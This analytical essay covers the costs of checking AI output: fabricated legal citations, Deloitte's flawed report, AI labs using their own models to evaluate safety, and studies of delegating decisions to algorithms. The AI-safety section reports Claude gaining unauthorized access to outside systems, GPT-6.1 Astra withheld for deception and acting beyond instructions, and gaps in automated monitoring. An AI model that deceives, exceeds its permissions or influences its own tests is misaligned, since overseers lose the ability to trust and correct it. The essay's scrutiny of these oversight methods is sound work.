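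The median penalty leaves out the harm to a lawyer's reputation. According to AEI, a Massachusetts judge refused to let T. Michael Morgan, one of the lawyers fined $1,000 in *Wadsworth*, appear in a later case there, partly because he had not shown that he had learned from the first. The $135 check would also be worth making if it had a one-in-230 chance of preventing a large award like the $31,100 in *Lacey*.

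A firm that considered only money would therefore nearly always confirm that its cases exist, but it might not read them all. Even if a brief were certain to contain an error and the court certain to find it, a $3,000 penalty in 27% of cases would average $810, less than the $1,010 cost of reading. Clients and courts would still want the lawyer to read the cases. In September 2026, for example, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. If such an error weakens an appeal, the client may spend years longer in prison.

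Checking citations costs more for people without a subscription to a commercial legal database. Liu and colleagues report that providers can charge up to $100 per query, so checking 27 citations could cost $2,700. Free US databases cover many cases but not all, so a failed search does not prove that a case is invented. In Canada, by contrast, anyone can search court judgments on one free site. People representing themselves are the most likely to lack access, and many would have no legal help without AI. An imperfect AI draft may still be better than nothing for some of them, but law firms do not have that excuse.

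Software can now do much of the citation checking. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which an AI agent found every non-existent citation. Software is less reliable at finding other errors. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an agent using GPT-5 found 84% of planted errors of all kinds, but only 41% of its flags were correct, so a lawyer would spend time on false alarms. Demir tested specialized models that choose which of several summaries matches a cited case, at less than $0.06 per 1,000 questions. When none was right, the most cautious model still picked one 30% of the time. These tools are cheap enough to use on every brief, but a citation that passes their checks may still be unsound.

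### What money leaves unexplained

Lawyers' beliefs about their colleagues explain part of the remainder. A lawyer who thinks there is a probability b that someone else has already checked will multiply the expected penalty by 1 − b. If the expected penalty is $340, as in the table's right-hand column at a 50% chance of detection, and she is 70% sure that a colleague has checked, her own check saves only $102. It costs $135, so she skips it. If everyone on the team thinks the same way, nobody checks, so adding lawyers can make a check less likely. The Criterion AI reports that in a Kansas patent case in February 2026, a judge fined five lawyers a combined $12,000 over false citations and quotations in one filing.

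Naming one person to check the citations would solve much of this at no extra cost. Fining everyone who signs, as the judge did in *Wadsworth*, gives each lawyer a reason to ask whether anyone has checked them. Several people may then check the same 27 cases, but that still costs far less than one serious error.

Diffusion of responsibility within a team cannot explain the fabricated citations filed by solo lawyers, who made up half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample. She found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools can produce false results. Vendors are partly to blame. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries.

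The clearest sign of inattention is that some lawyers repeated or left errors after a warning. K&L Gates resubmitted its brief with errors still in it when the special master was already checking the citations, so detection was almost certain. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four cases within 30 days. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist and deleted the quotation marks, but left his inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. Such a correction makes no sense as a calculated risk, though a lawyer who is short of time or embarrassed might well attempt it. This lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500 and spared the firm.

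### Have tougher sanctions worked?

Some courts have imposed much harsher sanctions than the $5,000 in *Mata*. The largest amount in Vaquill's count of US lawyer cases is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. In June 2026, an appeals court suspended two lawyers from practicing before it for six months. In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) nevertheless concludes that Rule 11 sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, partly because lawyers have a financial incentive not to comply. He found individual fines of only $250 to $7,500.

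The growing number of cases supports Rodriguez's point but doesn't prove it, because AI use has grown at the same time. In a 2025 survey he cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work. If AI-assisted filings tripled while cases only doubled, lawyers would have become more careful.

Punishment has probably not become more likely either. The share of the database's US cases that led to a monetary sanction fell from 19% (97 of 524) in 2025 to 9% (58 of 668) in 2026 up to late July, and referrals to disciplinary authorities fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, instead sees a crackdown in the database's figures. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to sanctions, and the figures include people representing themselves. Still, the figures suggest that courts have made a few penalties much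 larger without making a penalty more likely, so they are a poor test of whether consistent sanctions would work.

*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases and found that lawyers who promptly admitted the error faced serious consequences much less often. This leniency encourages lawyers to correct the record quickly, but it also makes skipping the check less risky for anyone prepared to apologize. Paying the people who find the errors may work better, because it makes detection more likely. In October 2026, a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

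To measure the effect of a new penalty, a court could run a citation checker on a random sample of filings from before and after the change and have a clerk look up the citations it flagged. This would estimate the rate of fabricated citations across all filings, including those in which nobody had noticed a problem.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Government consultants rarely face an opponent who checks their footnotes. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The report was published in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney,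 found that it cited more than a dozen works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to VTNews' *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*.

The department learned of the errors from a journalist on August 22. The journalist's questions appear in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a set of the department's emails and letters. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney. According to the journalist, the report used this article to support a recommendation, although Carney had argued in it against the kind of system under review.

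Deloitte (2025) explained the cause in a letter to the finance department. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze the system's computer code. But at the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform to complete and format citations, and to shorten a summary of Deanna Amato's lawsuit, which had helped to end Robodebt. Staff had been trained to check AI output against sources, but their review corrected only some of the errors.

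In its letter, Deloitte said it had told the employment department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, replied that Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause, and asked the firm to correct its statement. She demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value. She argued that the payment depended on a report that met professional quality standards, and that Deloitte had broken its internal policy on telling clients about AI use. Neither she nor Deloitte cited a contract clause on AI. Deloitte agreed to repay the instalment.

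Deloitte issued a corrected report in September and said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. The department agreed that the substance stood. A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a foundation. If the recommendations rested mainly on Deloitte's analysis of the code, the false references did little to weaken them but had never supported them. In either case, readers who took the footnotes as evidence were misled.

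The contract tied the final payment to a finished document, so Deloitte kept whatever it saved by producing the document faster. Suppose a report has 100 references and a consultant who costs A$100 an hour needs ten minutes to look up and format each one. That work costs about A$1,670. If AI does it in a few minutes, the buyer pays the same price and the supplier keeps nearly all the saving. The references look the same to the buyer, who must spend a similar sum to check whether they are real. Under an hourly contract, the buyer would get the saving, but the supplier would have less reason to use AI, even where it works well.

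Deloitte still had enough at stake to justify spending A$1,670 on the check, as long as the chance of being caught was above 1.7%, because it could lose A$97,587. As with the law firms, the amount at risk does not explain why the check was so poor. But the department relied on an outside academic to find the errors, and such a person might never have read a report on a less contentious subject.

The department could have protected itself with little effort. If one reference in ten is fake, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one fake, and an employee spending five minutes on each could look them up in under two hours. A contract could also require the supplier to attach the cited page of every source, much as Wingate now requires of his clerks. The supplier would then have to find each source before collecting its final payment.

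## AI developers using their own models to judge safety

AI companies use their own models to help judge whether those models are safe. The models analyze test results, repair the software that runs the tests and search records of how other models behaved. This saves staff time when a deadline is close, as it did for Deloitte's consultants, but a model may share the faults it is supposed to find.

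Competition makes the deadlines tight. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two related models in September 2026 and planned another Astra model for October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A developer loses sales during every week of extra testing, while users and strangers bear much of the harm from faults the tests miss. In the checking model, the developer therefore has a high cost of checking and bears a low share of the loss.

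### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

A system card describes a new AI model and the tests its developer ran on it. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyze results and fix problems "under time pressure." Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the system meant to measure it. It also warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

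Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was small. It believed its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the findings behind it may have come from software the model had helped repair. The first reason does not depend on that software, but it is a general belief about training, not a test of this model.

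Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, still made the formal decision about which safeguards Opus 4.6 needed, after staff had also consulted outside experts and run trials with human participants. Anthropic relied mostly on human judgment to assess whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Its benchmarks could no longer rule this out, so it asked 16 employees. None thought the model could do so with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. The model had no part in this survey, but the survey covered only 16 people, all employed by the developer, so it is not obviously better evidence than a model's analysis.

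A human review of the code changes would have cost little in wages, but the delay could have cost far more. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 changes could affect test scores and an engineer who costs $150 an hour needs two hours to review each one. The reviews would cost $60,000. Ten engineers would need a full working week to finish them, and if each day of delay cost the company $5 million in sales, the week would cost $35 million, almost 600 times as much. The company could avoid much of the delay by assigning more reviewers or by reviewing the code while other tests run.

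Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. It also covers automated monitoring of how staff use the models, and tests of that monitoring. Having Claude read a long risk assessment costs almost nothing and may reveal a gap in the argument, but its approval adds little independent evidence that Claude is safe.

In the card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from releasing it remained low, and that it was not more capable overall than a model Anthropic already had, Claude Mythos Preview. Comparing a new model with a more capable one makes the release decision less dependent on the latest tests. But if the developer misjudged the more capable model, the mistake carries over to the new one.

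### Too many transcripts to read

Developers have a strong argument for using models to read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

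Anthropic found three of the cases in July by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. It said it used an agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, discovered that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access. The fourth case was in that set.

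Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. The table shows what human review would have cost at five minutes per transcript and $100 an hour.

| Transcripts | Number | Reading time | Cost |
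|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 141,000 | 11,750 hours | $1.2 million |
| Reviewed by Claude in the wider search | 9.2 million | 767,000 hours | $77 million |
| Whole wider search | 481 million | 40 million hours | $4 billion |

The wider search covered too many transcripts for people to read, so most would have gone unread without automation. But a hundred people could have read the transcripts from the first search in about three weeks if each transcript took five minutes. Many records of long technical tests would take longer, but speed was probably as important a reason as volume for automating the first search.

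Developers can also check a model's grading by having people grade a sample of the same transcripts. If the model and the people agree on 950 of 1,000, the model is probably good enough to measure how often a common fault occurs. Measuring rare events is much harder. Suppose people read 10,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag, and found no incidents. They could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of the unflagged transcripts contained one, but that could still be as many as 140,000 transcripts.

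For rare events, checking whether the system finds cases that people already know about is more informative. Anthropic's search found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such cases would still have a 1-in-16 chance of finding all four. The four cases also resembled one another, since they all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

Neither method would necessarily have revealed the mistake in July. The agent missed a set of transcripts, so a sample of the ones it had searched could have looked perfect. Someone had to compare the search with a full list of tests to find the gap, and staff came close to doing this when they collected the files for METR. The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic published that model's system card without knowing about the incident. The incident was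 relevant to how safely the model behaved, although it does not contradict the card's statement about dangerous goals, because Anthropic attributed the four cases to reckless pursuit of the assigned task and found no attempt to hide it.

Other automated safeguards have failed without anyone noticing. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter that helped protect against chemical and biological misuse.

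Faults that a model shares with its grader are hard to measure. If both come from the same developer and had similar training, both may treat the same bad behavior as acceptable. A grader from another company might help, though it could have learned some of the same habits. People can label a sample to find faults they recognize, but they may miss those that a capable model makes look reasonable.

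### Rating how much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic published it to help the public follow how far AI is building its own successors.

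How much could errors by the rater distort the result? Suppose the rater labels each piece of work as led by Claude or by a person. Let t be the true share that Claude leads, a the fraction of Claude-led work that the rater recognizes, and f the fraction of human-led work that it wrongly credits to Claude. The measured share is then

a·t + f·(1 − t).

Since the measured share was under 1% in February, the rate at which the rater wrongly credited Claude can't have been much above 1%. If the rater was equally accurate in August, these errors could account for only about one of the 26 percentage points. Missing Claude's work could matter more, since the true share would be about 32% if the rater recognized only 80% of that work.

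This reasoning supports the reported increase only if the rater was consistent. A new rating model, or new kinds of work that were harder to classify, could have changed the error rates between February and August. What counts as "leading" a project is also a matter of judgment. It is unclear whether a high figure would serve Anthropic's interests. Such a figure might impress investors before a stock market listing, but it also strengthens the case for regulation, and the company's chief executive was calling for slower AI development at the time.

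A human check would be affordable. Researchers could rate a random sample of 400 pieces of work without seeing the model's ratings. At 20 minutes per piece and $150 an hour, the check would cost about $20,000 and estimate the share to within about four percentage points. It would also show where the researchers and the model disagreed. Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor measurements like this one, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

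### METR's reviews of the evidence

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It argued mainly that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that they are probably not severely misaligned, and that if they were, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many cases.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was probably low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples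 that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A safety test provides little reassurance if dangerous models would probably pass it too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that 95% of safe models pass the tests. If 80% of dangerous models also pass, a pass lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to about 8.6%. If just 10% of dangerous models pass, a pass lowers it to about 1.2%. METR did not estimate these rates, but its criticism also concerns how often the tests would miss a real problem.

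Its reason for agreeing, that capabilities are limited, also gets weaker with each stronger model, and developers will want to use the stronger models for more of the checking.

METR had limited access for this review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

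METR had much more internal data for a second review, published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outside review can also lead a developer to revise its public account. METR (2026) updated its review of the same subject in Anthropic's February risk report because it expected Anthropic to change the report.

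Replacing model graders with people would not fully solve the problem. The AI researcher Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test, and a human grader who saw the same answers could be misled too. Model graders are therefore probably better than the feasible alternatives for routine grading of huge numbers of transcripts, provided people check samples and how much the search covered. Letting a model repair its own tests without independent review of the changes is much harder to defend.

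### OpenAI holds back a model

AI developers sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception in alignment tests and had gone beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

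OpenAI held back a model that, Gangwar reports, was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Customers might pay more for persistence, so the same trait could increase both sales and risk. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

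OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, and held back certain larger runs for longer, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It restarted a large run on August 28 under stricter requirements. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin to use it. Such a rule makes it harder to postpone the safety decision until a launch date is close.

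OpenAI's own interests may also have favored caution. In August both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and a serious incident could have damaged such a sale. By late September AI companies were also under pressure to answer for their models' behavior, and executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI could therefore expect to bear a larger share of any harm itself. Waiting was also easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

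## Does following an algorithm reduce blame? Bail judges and experiments

It is hard to prove that an official followed a system's output to avoid blame. The two inquiries into Robodebt, for example, reached different conclusions about some of the same officials. Bail courts in Kentucky provide better evidence. In 2011 the state attached advice to a risk score that judges could already see, and the judges' decisions changed sharply. Researchers have also run experiments on whether people blame a decision-maker less when a machine was involved, and the results depend heavily on who is assigning the blame.

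### Advice added to a known score

After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for the person's release before trial. These can include money bail, and people who cannot pay it stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

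Kentucky's risk score came from a 12-question checklist, with points that officials had derived from a statistical model of past cases. It predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level, but not the exact score. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

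Starting June 8, 2011, a new state law advised judges not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but gave no advice on high-risk ones. A judge could override the advice by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk." *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, during which the state did not change how it calculated the risk score.

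To follow the advice, judges would have had to waive money bail far more often. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had waived money bail in only 32% of cases. The score ranked defendants by risk, and the legislature decided how many of them judges should release by choosing the cutoff. To match existing practice, it would have had to set the cutoff at 4 instead of 14.

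A judge who already knows that a defendant is a moderate risk learns nothing new about him from the state's advice to release moderate-risk defendants. If the advice still changed judges' decisions, it must have affected something other than what they knew about the defendant, such as the consequences they expected to face after a mistake.

Albright's model makes this precise. A judge who releases someone without money bail expects a cost of m·M, where m is the chance that the person misses court or is rearrested and M is the blame she would then face. If she requires money, she expects a cost of d·D, where d is the chance that the person stays in jail and D is the cost she attaches to jailing him. She requires money bail when

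m·M > d·D.

Suppose d is 50% and D is 20, so requiring money has a downside of 10 for the judge. If M is 100, she requires it whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10%. If the state's advice lowers M to 70, because part of the blame would go to the legislature, the threshold rises to about 14%. She then releases a defendant with a 12% risk without payment, even though she has learned nothing new about him.

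### Two ways to isolate the effect of the advice

Albright first compared how bail decisions changed for two groups, a method called difference in differences. Low-risk and moderate-risk defendants became subject to the advice in June 2011, and high-risk defendants did not. Comparing the two changes removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as judges becoming more lenient that summer. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50% from a base of 31%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, though Albright had less than three months of earlier data to check this.

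The second method, differences in discontinuities, focuses on defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. For example, a defendant scores 13 if he has another case pending (7 points), has missed court before (2), has a misdemeanor conviction (2) and has a history of drug abuse (2). The advice applies to him, but not to a defendant with the same history plus one old felony conviction, who scores 14.

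After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for people just below the line than for those just above it. Part of that gap had other causes, since judges heard "moderate" for the first group and "high" for the second, and people just above the line more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the advice. Judges waived money bail for 16% of people with a score of 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

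The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had previously ignored it, part of the change could come from new information. To estimate how often judges had used the levels before the law, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the advice was the same. Being labeled low instead of moderate raised a defendant's chance of release without money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. That implies judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the advice for people near the line to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%.

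Albright also looked at defendants with a score of zero who were accused only of a misdemeanor. A judge can see that these defendants are low risk without being told, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

### What else could explain the change

Together these checks are strong evidence that the advice itself changed decisions. The evidence that it did so by reducing blame is weaker, because Albright inferred the reduction from judges' behavior and did not observe anyone blaming them less. Some judges may have followed the advice out of respect for the legislature, or because it changed their view of what was fair. Overriding it also took slightly more effort, since the judge had to give a reason. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, just having to type in corrections led reviewers to make fewer of them.

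Albright offers anecdotes to support the blame explanation. In New York, for instance, judges reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright describes the mechanism more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions," which could include effort or disapproval as well as liability.

The estimates measure what judges decided, but not whether the additional people they released came back to court or who benefited most. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release, although the state had intended it as a reform.

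### How good are judges' overrides?

Whether it is good for judges to follow advice more often depends on how well they decide when they depart from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured this in a large mid-Atlantic city whose algorithm advised judges to release or detain each defendant. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges departed from the advice in 18% of cases.

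Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so researchers have to estimate how the algorithm's choices would have turned out. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's rota, which matched judges with defendants almost at random. Lenient judges released many people whom strict judges would have detained, and the later behavior of those people helped the researchers estimate what detained defendants would have done. For each judge, they estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They had the algorithm release the same share of defendants as the judge did, because otherwise a strict judge would have looked skilled merely for releasing few people.

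On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better to make those decisions at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and when they separated defendants by race and age.

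The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. The better judges showed no such drop.

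Most judges in this city were therefore delegating too little. Protecting them from blame for following the algorithm would probably have improved their decisions, even if their motives were selfish. But the same protection would discourage the best judges from making worthwhile overrides, since they would still be exposed to blame if one went wrong. When the system is bad, as Michigan's fraud rules were, rewarding staff for following it makes over-delegation worse.

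A city could let judges with good records override the algorithm more often, and it could estimate those records from past cases as the researchers did. The judges in the study averaged about 610 cases each, so a new judge would need time to build up a record.

### Do judges follow advice to protect themselves?

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained only 12% of those it recommended releasing. Some of the 54% got out by paying money bail, which the judge may not have expected. Even so, the pattern shows that many judges were willing to risk being blamed for ignoring a written warning if a defendant they released committed a crime. A judge who cared only about avoiding blame would almost never take that risk.

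Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking reelection became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The timing is good evidence that public scrutiny affects judges, but it does not show that they valued the algorithm as protection from blame, because detaining people before an election looks tough on crime with or without an algorithm. Kentucky is the better test of whether advice offers that protection, because the advice there favored the option that was riskier for the judge.

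### Punishing people who delegated to a machine

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether delegating to an algorithm protects people from blame, as judges may expect. Each of the 149 participants, at a German university, solved ten picture puzzles and then decided whether to use their own answers to determine another person's payment or to delegate the task. One group could delegate to another participant and the other group to an algorithm. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. If a randomly chosen answer was wrong, the other person missed out on a payment.

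The person affected could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. Participants chose an amount for each possible outcome before learning which had occurred. The table shows the average adjustments, converted to euros.

| Outcome | Group that could delegate to a person | Group that could delegate to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker's own answer was wrong | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
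| Delegate's answer was wrong | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |
| Decision-maker's own answer was right | +€2.03 | +€2.38 |
| Delegate's answer was right | +€2.09 | +€2.70 |

On average, people paid a reward even after a failure, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. People who had delegated to a machine that failed received €0.44 more than people who had failed themselves, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a person who failed made almost no difference to the reward.

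The result is suggestive but fragile. The tests compared outcomes within each group, so they do not show that machines offered more protection than people did. Delegating to a machine that succeeded also brought €0.32 more than succeeding alone. That difference was not significant, but it is large enough that participants may have liked the choice to use the machine, whatever the outcome. Feier and colleagues call for replication in other settings.

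The participants did not clearly take advantage of this leniency. In the machine group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who delegated mainly thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which, for the person being paid, was a sensible reason to delegate.

### Blaming a judge who followed an algorithm

The public was less forgiving of a judge. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, described a repeat drunk driver to 2,765 Americans in two surveys. In every version, a judge gave the man probation, and he then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. The judge either decided alone or received advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, and followed or rejected it. Participants rated how much the judge was to blame.

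A judge who followed the algorithm received slightly more blame than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale, although Ozer and colleagues had predicted less. A judge who rejected an algorithm's advice to imprison the man received 6% more than one who decided alone. People blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Whether the advice came from the algorithm, the officer or both made no significant difference.

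These effects were small, and in a second study with 1,423 people they were no longer significant. The algorithm probably neither protected the judge from blame nor did much harm to the judge's reputation. The second study also suggested why it didn't protect the judge. Some participants thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had abandoned the duty to use their own judgment, and they blamed the judge more. People who trusted experts more were harsher on a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice.

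The experiment covered only one kind of mistake, releasing someone who then does harm. Nobody can tell whether a person kept in jail would have done harm if released, so a judge who follows advice to detain rarely has to explain an error. Judges might therefore still have a reason to follow harsh advice, even if an algorithm doesn't protect them from blame for lenient mistakes.

### Blaming a public body

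People can also blame organizations for what their systems do. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025), Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, where the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the government in 2021. They compared reactions to discrimination by an algorithm and by people. Participants did not hold public organizations to a lower standard when an algorithm was at fault.

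Participants did assign more responsibility to an organization that had developed its algorithm in-house than to one that had obtained it from outside. By that measure, Amsterdam would have faced more blame for Smart Check, which it developed itself, than Michigan did for MiDAS, which it bought. Yet an agency that builds its own system may find it easier to inspect and correct, while a buyer may depend on the vendor for both. If officials know the public reacts this way, they have a reason to buy a system even though they may have less control over it.

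In their earlier experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied whether officials follow algorithms, while this survey examined how citizens judge the organization afterward. An agency could therefore have careful staff and still benefit from buying its system from an outside supplier.

### Using AI to feel less responsible

People may also delegate to avoid blaming themselves. In an experiment in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the stranger a code needed to receive the money. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the other participants did.

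Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and Tontrup and Sprigman found that those with a generous disposition were more likely to do so. This is evidence against the possibility that the people who involved it were less generous to begin with. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to involve it. Another group could use an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, which helps separate the effect of ChatGPT's apparent agency from the effect of using any tool.

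In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied a decision from which participants gained nothing. In two studies with 5,639 people in total, participants chose between giving one child a mosquito net and giving seven children vitamin A supplements. Both donations reduce the risk of death. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, either to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. The researchers carried out one in ten of the donations, except in a hypothetical version of the second study, which involved no donations.

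| Participants and decision | Delegated when an AI was available | Delegated when a person was available |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, real donation | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| German and US samples, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| German and US samples, hypothetical | 25.9% | 20.7% |

In every group, most people decided for themselves, but those who could delegate to an AI did so about twice as often when the donation was real. People often object in surveys to machines making moral decisions, but some of these participants were glad to hand one over when they had the burden of making it.

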